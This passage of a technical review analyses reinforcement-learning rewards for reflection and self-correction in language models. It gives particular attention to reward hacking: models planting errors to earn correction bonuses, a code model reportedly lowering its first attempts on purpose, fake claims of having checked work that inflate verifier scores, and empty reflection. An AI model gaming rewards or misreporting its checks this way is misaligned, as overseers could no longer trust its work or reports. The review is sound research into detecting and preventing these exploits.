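A judge can assess reflections inside an ordinary thinking trace, with no separate attempts. RLERR starts with fine-tuning. The model criticises its own solutions to problems with known answers, and Wang and colleagues train it on the critiques that reach the right conclusion. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(q, y)\bigr], \qquad 0 \le R(q,y) \le 10$$

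where *R* is the score that a judge such as GPT-4o gives to the reflection in trace *y* on question *q*. The judge applies five principles:

- Truthfulness: the reflection correctly judges whether the earlier step was right.
- Constructiveness: it offers a valid correction or a specific next step.
- Specificity: it locates the error, such as the double count in step 3.
- Substantiveness: it checks the work properly, for instance by deriving a result again.
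- Information gain: it breaks out of a loop or opens a useful new line of reasoning.

The score depends first on whether the reflection is truthful. A reflection that calls a right step wrong or a wrong step right can't score above 2, however detailed it is. One that finds an error but doesn't fix it gets 3 to 5, one that successfully repairs the error gets 6 to 8, and one that checks by a different method gets 9 or 10.

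A clean trace that reaches 40 and confirms it by counting the numbers from 1 to 12 could therefore outscore the repaired example. That ranking may be fair, but in training it rewards the model for adding a second derivation to answers that don't need one.

The scoring guide is also ambiguous about failed checks. A reflection such as "Wait, let me check. 15 + 10 = 25, so the total is right" confirms a wrong step, so it should score at most 2, but it also repeats the same wrong logic, which the guide lists under 3 to 5. The maximum of 2 for untruthful reflections presumably takes priority. The guide also doesn't explain how to give a single score to a long trace that contains one good repair and many empty checks.

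The judge isn't given a reference answer, so it has to verify the mathematics itself. He and colleagues' DeltaBench results showed that judges often fail at this on long traces. Wang and colleagues warn that their trained model may become overcautious and try to correct valid steps.

It is also unclear exactly what RLERR rewards. The formula contains only the judge's score, but in the discussion of the results, RLERR combines that score with a reward for the right answer. In the tests, the combination was more accurate than either part alone.

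### Why the Effective Reflection Ratio can rise without a repair

To measure whether reflection is useful, Wang and colleagues define the Effective Reflection Ratio (ERR) over *n* responses:

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Accuracy}(y_i)\,R(y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(y_i)}$$

Here accuracy is 1 or 0, and *R*(*y*ᵢ) is the number of reflections in response *i*, counted by keywords. Every keyword in a correct response counts as an effective reflection, whether or not the model found an error there. Han and colleagues' pilot study suggests that most such reflections change nothing.

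Suppose a model writes two correct traces with 5 keywords each and two wrong ones with 15 each. The ratio is 10/40, or 0.25. It can double in two ways without a single repair:

| Change | Keywords in correct traces | Keywords in wrong traces | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Each correct trace gains 10 empty checks | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Each wrong trace loses 10 keywords | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

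In the second row, the model writes "wait" more often after it has found the right answer. In the third, it stops sooner on problems it still gets wrong. Something like the third case could easily happen in practice. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that incorrect solutions contain excessive reflection and trains models with a penalty for it. If such a penalty removed keywords mainly from wrong traces, the ratio would rise even if accuracy stayed the same.

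The ratio also depends heavily on accuracy, and would equal it if every trace had the same number of keywords. On AIME 2024, RLERR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ratio from 0.26 to 0.50 and its accuracy from 55.6% to 63.1%. Assuming both figures describe the same traces, wrong traces averaged about 3.6 times as many keywords as correct ones before training and 1.7 times as many afterwards. If that imbalance had stayed the same, the rise in accuracy would have raised the ratio only to about 0.32. Most of the increase therefore reflects the smaller gap in keyword use between wrong and correct traces, which doesn't measure how many errors the model repaired.

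Wang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which the 7-billion-parameter model reviewed another model's solutions to the 30 AIME problems. Seven of those solutions had the right answer. Before any of the new training, the reviewer fixed one wrong answer and spoiled two right ones. After fine-tuning on critiques, it fixed four and spoiled one, and after RLERR it fixed nine and spoiled one.

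These are real changes from wrong to right, so they are better evidence than the ratio. But the model was correcting someone else's work in a separate turn, and could have simply solved the problem afresh. After RLERR, 50% of the answers were right when it reviewed a solution, compared with 63.1% when it worked alone. The wrong solutions may have misled it on some problems.

### The likelihood of a reference response

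A story has no single right answer, so a before-and-after comparison of correctness is impossible. Jiang and colleagues use a reference response instead and measure how likely the model considers it as the reasoning proceeds. If *x* is the request, *y*_ref the reference response and *s*₁ to *s*ⱼ the steps so far, they compute log *P*ⱼ = log *P*(*y*_ref | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ⱼ). A step is a productive reflection if it contains a word or phrase such as "wait" or "but" and makes log *P*ⱼ higher than it was after the previous step. (Their printed formula leaves out the condition about words, but their text requires it.) With *C* productive reflections, the reward is

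$$R_{\text{self}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{C}{2}\right)$$

One productive reflection earns a reward of 0.46, two earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96. The tanh function keeps the reward below 1, so a model gains little by adding more reflections after the first few.

In the divisibility example, with 40 as the reference answer, step 5 would probably count as effective reflection because it contains "Wait" and makes 40 much more likely. If the model corrected the total without using a listed word, it would earn nothing from this part of the reward. An error-free trace without a listed word would also earn nothing, so this part favours a repaired trace over an error-free one.

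Jiang and colleagues count productive reflections regardless of how much each one raises the likelihood of the reference, so that local fluctuations don't dominate the reward. This also means that a tiny increase counts as much as a large one, and decreases aren't penalized. If an ordinary step lowers log *P* from −100 to −120 and a reflection raises it to −115, the reflection gets full credit even though the reference is less likely than it was at the start.

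A second reward, *R*_rank, is the share of other responses in the group that make the reference less likely than the scored response does. For writing tasks, the total is 0.3*R*_rank + 0.7*R*_self. These weights favour reflection so strongly that the worst response in a group gets 0.32 if it has one productive reflection, more than the 0.30 the best response gets if it has none. Mathematics problems in the same training run use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

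The method avoids a judge during training, but it needs a good reference response for every writing task. It also assumes that reasoning is better if it makes that response more likely, so it could penalise a good story that takes a different direction. On a sample of writing tasks, rankings based on the reference's likelihood correlated moderately with those of strong judge models (Spearman's ρ of about 0.58).

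An 8-billion-parameter model trained with both rewards scored 72.9 on a creative-writing benchmark. With the reflection reward alone, it scored 68.6, below the 71.9 it had reached before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this reward encourages overthinking when it isn't tied to the quality of the final text. Compared with using both rewards, removing the reflection reward lowered the score by 1.6 points on that benchmark and by 8.2 points on a test of longer writing. The standard deviations on the longer-writing test are about 10 points, so the larger drop may also be due to chance.

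## Can a model earn correction rewards by planting errors?

In principle, a model can earn rewards by planting errors if one score covers the whole response and is higher for a response that repairs a mistake than for one that makes none. A planted error is a mistake that a model makes because correcting it earns reward. The model doesn't have to intend this, since reinforcement learning makes any behavior that scored well more likely. The problem is older than language models. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can earn more by making messes.

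With SCoRe's bonus of 10(*r*₂ − *r*₁), a fixed mistake totals 11 over both attempts, while two right answers total 2. A right answer followed by a wrong one totals −9, and two wrong answers total 0. Let ρ be the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes and δ the share of right ones that it spoils. The average totals are then

$$\text{wrong first answer: } 11\rho \qquad\qquad \text{right first answer: } 2(1-\delta) - 9\delta = 2 - 11\delta$$

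A wrong first answer therefore earns more whenever ρ + δ is above 2/11, or about 18%. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its right ones, so ρ + δ was about 40%. If the first attempt had received credit for the total reward, training would have favoured wrong first answers from the start, partly because a model can't spoil an answer that is already wrong.

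SCoRe avoids rewarding planted errors by crediting the first attempt only for its own answer. An ordinary thinking trace gets one overall score, so an error and its correction aren't scored separately. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even a correction bonus of 0.01 could make training favour a trace with a planted and corrected error over a clean one.

In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues passed 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first. Planting an error earned less than answering correctly twice because the correction bonus was only α = 1. Two correct answers earned the first attempt 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while a mistake that was then fixed earned it 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a larger bonus would have done.

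### What happened in training

The clearest evidence comes from small models that write computer programs. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write a program and then revise it. They warn that a reward based only on improvement may lead a model to make its first attempt worse on purpose. Their method, CoCoS, uses the reward

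$$R = \gamma r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. The right-hand form shows the weakness. If γ is below 1 and the second program stays the same, a worse first program raises the reward.

| γ | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | First-attempt scores often fell |
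| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The model learned to correct itself |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The model didn't learn to correct itself |

Cho and colleagues describe the fall at γ = 0 as deliberate. They chose γ = 0.5, which reduces the incentive to plant errors but doesn't remove it, because a corrected program still earns twice the reward of one that was right from the start.

First-attempt accuracy still held up. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 45.0% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 43.8% for the original model when its prompt included three worked examples. The average payoffs may explain this. If each program counts as either right or wrong, a wrong first attempt earns more on average only when ρ + δ is above γ. The trained model fixed about 20% of its wrong programs and spoiled 4% of its right ones, a total of about 24%, well short of the 50% needed. At γ = 0, fixing any wrong programs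 at all would be enough. But these rates are averages over honest mistakes. A model that plants an error could have solved the problem, so it would probably fix the error more often.

SCoRe's other protection, a penalty that keeps first attempts close to the original model's, didn't transfer to these small models. When Cho and colleagues applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They suspect that the model's two attempts were so alike that restricting the first also restricted the second. When the second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

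No such collapse occurred in a test on video questions, even though the model could have earned more reward by planting errors and fixing them. Lin and colleagues compared their own method with final-answer training that also included a correction bonus. An answer that was right throughout earned 1, a corrected answer earned 1 + *c*, and every token in the response shared the credit. First-answer accuracy barely changed on any of the three benchmarks, and the largest drop was from 58.3% to 57.9%.

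Repairs may have been too rare for planting errors to increase the model's reward. The model fixed about 26% of its wrong first answers when it looked up new video frames, and about 6% when it only looked again at frames it had already seen. At the 26% rate, *c* would have to be about 2.8 before a wrong first answer earned more on average than a right one that the model kept. Crediting the first answer only for its own correctness raised first-answer accuracy on one benchmark from 60.3% to 61.0%, but this gain is small, and Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

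### A reward that removes the profit

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they observed the exploit in their own code, though they don't say how often it occurred or how severe it was. Their method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to defend or revise its answer when challenged. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer. It reads that challenge, decides whether the challenge's answer is right, and gives a final answer.

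The reward is

$$R = r_1 + 0.4\,v + \beta\,r_2 - 0.5\,(\text{capitulation} + \text{stubbornness})$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 if the first and final answers are right, and *v* is 1 if the ruling is right. Capitulation means giving up a right answer, and stubbornness means staying wrong when the challenge had the right answer. The multiplier β is 2 if the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, because the model then has to find the answer afresh, and 1 otherwise. A separate rule penalises badly formatted output.

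The table gives the reward when the final answer and the ruling are both right.

| First answer | Challenge | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 |

A planted error therefore never earns more than a right first answer, and it lowers the reward by 1 whenever the challenge supplies the correction. At best the model breaks even, and only if it recovers without help from the challenge. On the researchers' test, a trained 8-billion-parameter model found the right answer in only 4.3% of cases where both its own answer and the challenge were wrong. However, any β above 2 would make a planted error earn more than a right first answer when the model recovers without help.

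Self-Disagreement relies only on its payoffs to protect against planted errors. Unlike SCoRe, it credits both answers with the same total reward, so a badly chosen weight would reward the first answer for being wrong.

Abbasloo and Cheng also checked for signs of cheating. First-answer accuracy rose during training in every version, including one that rewarded only the first answer, so they treat this result as a safeguard and not as evidence that the method works. They then checked whether the model was fixing its answers by copying the challenge. The final answer matched the challenge's 69% of the time in the version that rewarded only the first answer, and 39% to 42% of the time in versions that rewarded the ruling. Without the ruling, the answers matched 71% of the time. Badly formatted answers made up less than 2% of the output in these versions.

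These checks would catch a general decline in first answers, but they could miss selective planting. Average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. That average could still have risen if the model had learned to plant easily fixed errors on 1% of questions. A more direct check would take questions that the model almost always gets right in a single attempt, then count its wrong first answers when it can revise. The researchers point out that a model which rejects justified challenges would also pass their checks, which is why the reward penalises stubbornness.

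### Paying only when the answer is right

Another common safeguard is to reward good behaviour only in responses with correct answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, adopted this safeguard after training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching. The original reward added a score for the answer to several scores for behaviour, such as basing the answer on retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. During training the reward reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, as the agent earned points for looking careful. Doubling the maximum response length didn't stop the run from collapsing later, so Verma blames the structure of the reward.

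The revised reward is

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,B$$

where *f* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference answer, *B* is the total for behaviour, and σ is the logistic function. A completely wrong answer earns nothing for behaviour, a half-right one earns 31% of *B*, and a fully right one earns 73%. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. This is one developer's account of one project, and some of the planned comparisons didn't finish.

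The rewarded behaviours involved searching, but the same rule could apply to reflection. Suppose a correct answer to the divisibility problem earns 1 and any reflection that announces a correction earns another 0.5. For simplicity, the gate here is either fully open or fully closed.

| Trace | Bonus for any answer | Bonus only for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, answers 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty "wait", answers 35 | 0.5 | 0 |
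| Empty "wait", answers 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plants the total 25, corrects it to 20, answers 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The gate stops a model from collecting the bonus for empty reflection instead of solving the problem. The model could still add empty reflection to right answers unless the bonus also required a change from a false claim to a true one. Even that requirement wouldn't stop planting, because correcting a planted 25 to 20 does change a false claim to a true one, and the answer is right, so the planted error passes every check that a genuine error would.

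A limit of one bonus per trace wouldn't solve this either, because here a trace with a single planted error already earns more than the clean trace. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that a one-time bonus prevents a model from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which course of action earns most. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller to decide when a language model should check or revise its work, rewards only the quality of the final result. It argues that rewarding checks or revisions directly may favour unnecessary steps.

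Gating also has a drawback on hard problems. Verma warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the behaviour scores. A model that never solves a problem would then earn no more for fixing one of its two mistakes than for fixing neither.

### Charging for the mistake

Planting pays because the reward counts the repair and ignores the mistake that made it necessary. Potential-based shaping counts both. The method comes from a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, which *TACO* (2026) restates with a short proof. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state that a model can reach, and each step earns the change in potential. If the model passes through states *s*₀ to *s*_T and there is no discounting, the extra rewards add up to

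$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final potential is always zero, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every response to a question, so the extra rewards can't change which way of answering is best.

A natural potential for reasoning traces is the valid probability from Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), Gan and colleagues' verifier. A break then lowers the reward by about as much as its repair raises it. The table uses the scores invented earlier for the divisibility example, which start at 1.

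| Step | Valid probability | Pay for every change | Pay only for rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 15 multiples of 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2. 10 multiples of 6 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3. 25 in total | 0.10 | −0.86 | 0 |
| 4. 60 − 25 = 35 | 0.13 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 5. "Wait", so 20 in total | 0.91 | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| 6. 60 − 20 = 40 | 0.92 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Total | | −0.08 | +0.82 |

A clean five-step trace, with the same break and repair probabilities at each step as step 1, would end at 0.91. If the reward counted every change, the clean trace would earn −0.09, almost the same as the repaired trace. If the reward counted only rises, the clean trace would earn nothing and the repaired trace would earn 0.82.

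Rewarding only rises also encourages repetition, since a model that made and fixed the same mistake ten times would earn about 8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent rewarded for reaching landmarks, which may circle one forever and never reach its destination. If the reward subtracts as much for falls as it adds for rises, going in circles gains nothing.

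Counting every change instead of only rises also affects the credit that individual steps get. In the version of GRPO with process rewards, each step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. Before GRPO rescales the scores, the mistake in step 3 would get +0.82 if only rises counted, because it would also get credit for the later repair. When every change counts, the mistake gets −0.04 and the repair in step 5 gets +0.79.

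But step 4, which builds on the mistake, also gets +0.82, because it starts from a low score and anything that follows looks like progress. In theory this doesn't matter, because every next step from the same point gets the same boost. But GRPO compares whole answers, not different continuations from one point, so the boost doesn't cancel out. *TACO* acknowledges a related gap. It rewards the change in whether the model would answer correctly before and after using a tool. Because it combines this reward with GRPO's group comparison, it presents the 1999 result as support for the design, not as a guarantee.

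### What shaping gives up

The totals of −0.08 and −0.09 hold only without the condition that the final potential is zero. Meeting that condition would mean subtracting the trace's last score of 0.92 at the end, which would bring every trace's total to exactly −1. The mistake and its repair would still earn different rewards, but a method that uses only the total for each trace would learn nothing from them.

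Without the repayment, the total is the last valid probability minus 1. This favours traces that the verifier rates as sound at the end, so the original guarantee no longer applies, but planting errors still gains nothing because the total depends only on the final score. *Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, deliberately leaves out the repayment. Its potential reaches 1 only when the task's verifier passes the result, so any success scores higher than any failure, but partial progress also counts towards the score. *SHAPE* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to language-model reasoning with a discount that depends on length. The terms then cancel exactly only if the same discounts apply when the rewards are added up.

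Shaping also removes the extra push towards correction that SCoRe's bonus was meant to provide. The bonus is the change in a potential that is 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it leaves out the change made by the first attempt. Adding the missing 10*r*₁ would raise the total reward for two right answers to 12 and leave a fixed mistake at 11. The total is then *r*₁ + 11*r*₂, which only rewards right answers, with more weight on the last one. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that losing the extra push can matter in practice. At γ = 1 their reward also reduces to the final result, and their model didn't learn to correct itself.

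### Errors in the verifier

All of this assumes that the verifier's scores are right. Potential-based shaping does protect against one kind of error: if the verifier overlooks a planted mistake, the score stays high, so correcting the mistake can barely raise it. A reward based directly on RSP's repair probability would lack this protection, because the verifier sometimes gives high repair probabilities to steps with nothing to repair.

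That leaves the last score, which a model can raise by making its reasoning look sound. Suppose a trace has reached a total of 35, with a scored probability of 0.13 that it is valid, and the model adds, "I have checked the overlap and the total is right." If that sentence raises the score to 0.60, the trace gains 0.47 for a fake correction. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in models trained on human feedback, which can become more persuasive and lead people to accept wrong answers more often.

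Long training gives a model more chances to find such weaknesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a model trained to write critiques, which earned a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers changed the scoring prompt to check for repetition first, which blocks that particular exploit.

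A potential based on rollouts barely falls when the model makes a mistake it usually corrects, a weakness that Xie and colleagues tried to remove from rollout labels. If continuations succeed 95% of the time before a planted mistake and 93% after it, the potential falls by only 0.02. The model gains no reward by planting the mistake, but such a small penalty does little to discourage it.

Giving the final answer more weight limits the damage. If a right answer earns 1 and the shaping total counts for 0.2, the verifier's scores can change the reward by at most 0.2, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by those scores, and GRPO's normalization scales the differences up to full size. Gan and colleagues use process scores in these groups, where checking the final answer can't reveal a verifier's mistake.

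## Do models learn to recover from errors when only the final answer is rewarded?

A model can learn to recover from errors when only the final answer is rewarded, but most of the measured gain in accuracy comes from better first answers. Reports about this kind of training often combine the claims that reflection becomes more common, that it repairs errors, and that these repairs are why accuracy rises. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can write "wait" more often without fixing anything, and it can become more accurate by making fewer mistakes in the first place.

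### How credit reaches a repair

When only the final answer is rewarded, GRPO reinforces a mistake as strongly as the repair that saves the answer. The model therefore can't learn from a single trace which of the two helped, but it can learn this from a comparison with other answers.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the divisibility problem. Four have no errors, three double count and stop at 35, and one double counts and then repairs the mistake. The five right answers each get an advantage of 0.77, and the three wrong ones each get −1.29.

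| What the trace does | Traces | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the double count | 4 | 0.77 |
| Double counts, with or without a repair | 4 | −0.77 |
| Double counts and repairs it | 1 | 0.77 |
| Double counts and doesn't repair it | 3 | −1.29 |

On average, training makes the double count less likely and the repair more likely. But it also reinforces whatever else appears in the traces that reach the right answer. If each of the four clean traces ends with an empty "Wait, let me check", each of those checks gets as much credit as the one real repair. Reflection can therefore become more common without the model getting better at repairing errors.

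The reward also tends to favour avoiding a mistake over repairing it. Let *e* be the chance that the model double counts and ρ the chance that it then repairs the mistake, so that its accuracy is 1 − *e*(1 − ρ). Treat these as two separate choices, each with its own logit. The push towards avoiding the mistake is then stronger than the push towards repairing it by a factor of

$$\frac{1-e}{\rho}$$

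In the group above, *e* is 0.5 and ρ is 0.25, so the factor is 2. If the model repaired only 5% of its double counts, the factor would be 10. This is a simplification, because the same network makes both choices, but it suggests a model that rarely repairs mistakes will mostly learn to avoid them. Similarly, in Kumar and colleagues' plain two-attempt training, the model improved its first attempt and then no longer changed it.

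### Reflection before and after training

The best-known evidence that answer-only training increases reflection comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek's researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero no worked examples before reinforcement learning, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what it explored. Its traces still came to include more checking and alternative approaches. The limit on answer length also affected how long the traces became. When the researchers doubled it to 65,536 tokens about four-fifths of the way through training, both length and accuracy jumped.

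DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already tended to reflect before reinforcement learning. When *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested it on 500 MATH questions, the model's answers contained expressions such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified an existing tendency.

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same habit in a much smaller pretrained model, with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500, it reflected in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers then gave it partial traces from a reasoning model built on it, each cut off just before the word "wait". With these traces, the pretrained model reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the reasoning model did so almost every time. The pretrained model can therefore reflect in a suitable context, although it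 may partly have been imitating the style of the traces. The researchers counted reflections without checking whether they repaired any errors.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through several stages of one model's development. It also reviews contrary reports, including one that self-verification emerged through reinforcement learning in a trillion-parameter model. That report doesn't give the original model's rate of reflective words, so it's hard to tell whether the behaviour was new or amplified.

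Answer-only training doesn't always increase reflection. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) counted responses containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" on six mathematics tests. These words became more common as a model trained on a single problem, especially after about 1,250 steps, when its responses also grew longer. They became slightly less common in a model trained on about 1,200 problems, as its responses grew shorter.

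### How often reflection corrects an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what happens after a reasoning model reaches its first answer. They studied eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks, collecting 3,427 traces from each model. Some were trained with reinforcement learning and others to imitate traces from stronger models.

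The researchers had a language model mark every line in each trace that stated a candidate answer. The model only had to recognise when a line gave the quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94%. A program then tested whether each candidate was right, and the researchers treated the text between two successive candidates as a reflection.

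More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because many reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to fix. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model ends up correcting, which can be estimated from Kang and colleagues' results for one 8-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy was 80.9% when it was stopped at its first candidate answer and 84.7% when it continued. Continuing therefore reduced its error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth. On MATH-500, the error rate fell from 5.6% to 2.6%, or by more than half. These estimates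 may be somewhat high, because the program that detected candidate answers could have stopped some traces too early.

The method also misses repairs that come before the first candidate. In the divisibility example, step 4 gives 35 as a candidate, so the correction to 40 counts as a change from wrong to right. If the model had corrected the double count right after step 3, 40 would have been its first candidate and the study would have recorded no repair.

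*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines changes of direction in the middle of a reasoning trace. These were rare, and traces that contained them were generally less accurate throughout training. Changes that met a stricter definition of an "aha moment", which required improved performance, were even rarer. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing direction is harmful, since a model may change direction more often when a problem is hard or its first approach is failing.

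### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of each model's gain came from its first answers and how much from later reflection.

| Model | Gain from first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| 32 billion parameters | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

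This is the strongest evidence that better reflection after an answer isn't the main reason accuracy rises. However, both models had already learned from long traces, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a model that rarely reflects. Some of the gain from first answers may also come from the model repairing errors better before it states any answer.

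The repair rate can also rise while the gain from reflection barely changes, because better first answers leave fewer errors to fix. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.7%, and reflection added 2.0 points before training and 2.1 after it. The changes match the table, but the starting values are invented. Reflection would then have fixed a net 5.0% of wrong first answers before training and 6.5% after it.

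Reflection in training data can help a model even when it doesn't teach the model to repair errors. Kang and colleagues took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of the training set, cutting every trace after its first candidate answer in one version, after its second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered only about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

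Training on the longest version of the traces from Qwen3-8B gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection for 0.3. The researchers suggest that further reflection shows a model several ways to solve a problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time.

Those traces had to contain the right answer many times, so they may have included few corrections. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore varied how often they used corrective traces. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. The repair rate below is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong.

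| Problems with a corrective trace | Repair rate, Llama 8B | Accuracy, Llama 8B | Repair rate, Qwen 7B | Accuracy, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Training on more examples of correction didn't make either model better at correcting itself. But the models learned by imitating another model's repairs, and Kumar and colleagues had already found that learning to fix one set of mistakes can transfer poorly to a model's own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on the model's current mistakes might work better.

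Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether reflection raises accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that reflection in R1-Zero didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy. Zhu and colleagues, who had studied reflection in the pretrained model, tested what happens when it is strengthened or weakened. They averaged a model's internal activity just before it reflected, subtracted the average at similar points where it didn't, and used the difference to adjust how much the model reflected. Strengthening reflection raised accuracy by up to 12%, while weakening it shortened answers by more than 32% with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that reflection can help in some settings, although the adjustment may also have changed other aspects of the reasoning.

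### An ability that models rarely use

Models may be able to repair more errors than they do. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps in reasoning traces into 17 types. They found that the models they studied often checked for errors, but much less often explained the cause of an error or changed strategy in response.

In one successful trace, DeepSeek-R1 calculates that a triangle has an area of 81, although the problem gives 288 as the area of just part of it. The model identifies its mistake, which was to use coordinates meant only for drawing the figure, and starts again. In many other traces, it restarts without identifying what went wrong.

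Checks after the first answer rarely helped. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers this way, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace off after the first wrong answer and added instructions and examples that prompted the model to explain the cause of an error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. With these additions, the model corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69.3%).

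This suggests that the models' training had left some of their ability to repair errors unused. But the researchers intervened only when they knew the answer was wrong, and they don't report how many cases a simple second attempt would have fixed. Asking for deeper reflection on every answer could make some right answers wrong. On the MATH and AIME problems in the study, DeepSeek-R1 got 1,773 answers right and 158 wrong. If the prompt fixed 69.3% of the wrong answers, changing just over 6% of the right ones to wrong would cancel the gain. Newer models may also need less prompting, since MiniMax-M2 monitored its own work more effectively.

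Prompted reflection has been less reliable on tasks with no single right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models to write trick questions for a psychology test. Each question needed one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and couldn't copy a known question. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1% after the models analysed their failures and tried again. In 80.8% of the failures the researchers classified, the model repeated the same kind of fault. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more from reflection than the others.

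### Being challenged and noticing an error

A model can also revise its answer because someone else challenges it. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this by giving Qwen3-8B arguments against its answers to 327 questions. The arguments came from 15 other models and from Qwen3-8B itself. The correct response was to keep a right answer when the challenge was wrong, and to give up a wrong answer when the challenge was right.

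The researchers compared the original model with two trained versions. One was rewarded only for giving the right answer in a single attempt. The other was trained with Self-Disagreement, which also rewards correct rulings on challenges.

| Version | Ended right when it should keep its answer | Ended right when it should yield |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy only | 50.0% | 83.6% |
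| Ruling also rewarded | 88.9% | 53.3% |

Over 290 steps of training that rewarded only accuracy, the model's first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of right answers it abandoned when challenged also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%. The second figure varied between checkpoints but trended upward across 30 of them.

Rewarding the ruling made the model keep right answers much more often but accept valid challenges less often. To check whether it had only become less likely to change its answers, the researchers gave every version of the model the same first answers and challenges. In this test, the average of the two success rates was about 5 points higher after training, so the model had also become somewhat better at distinguishing valid challenges from invalid ones.

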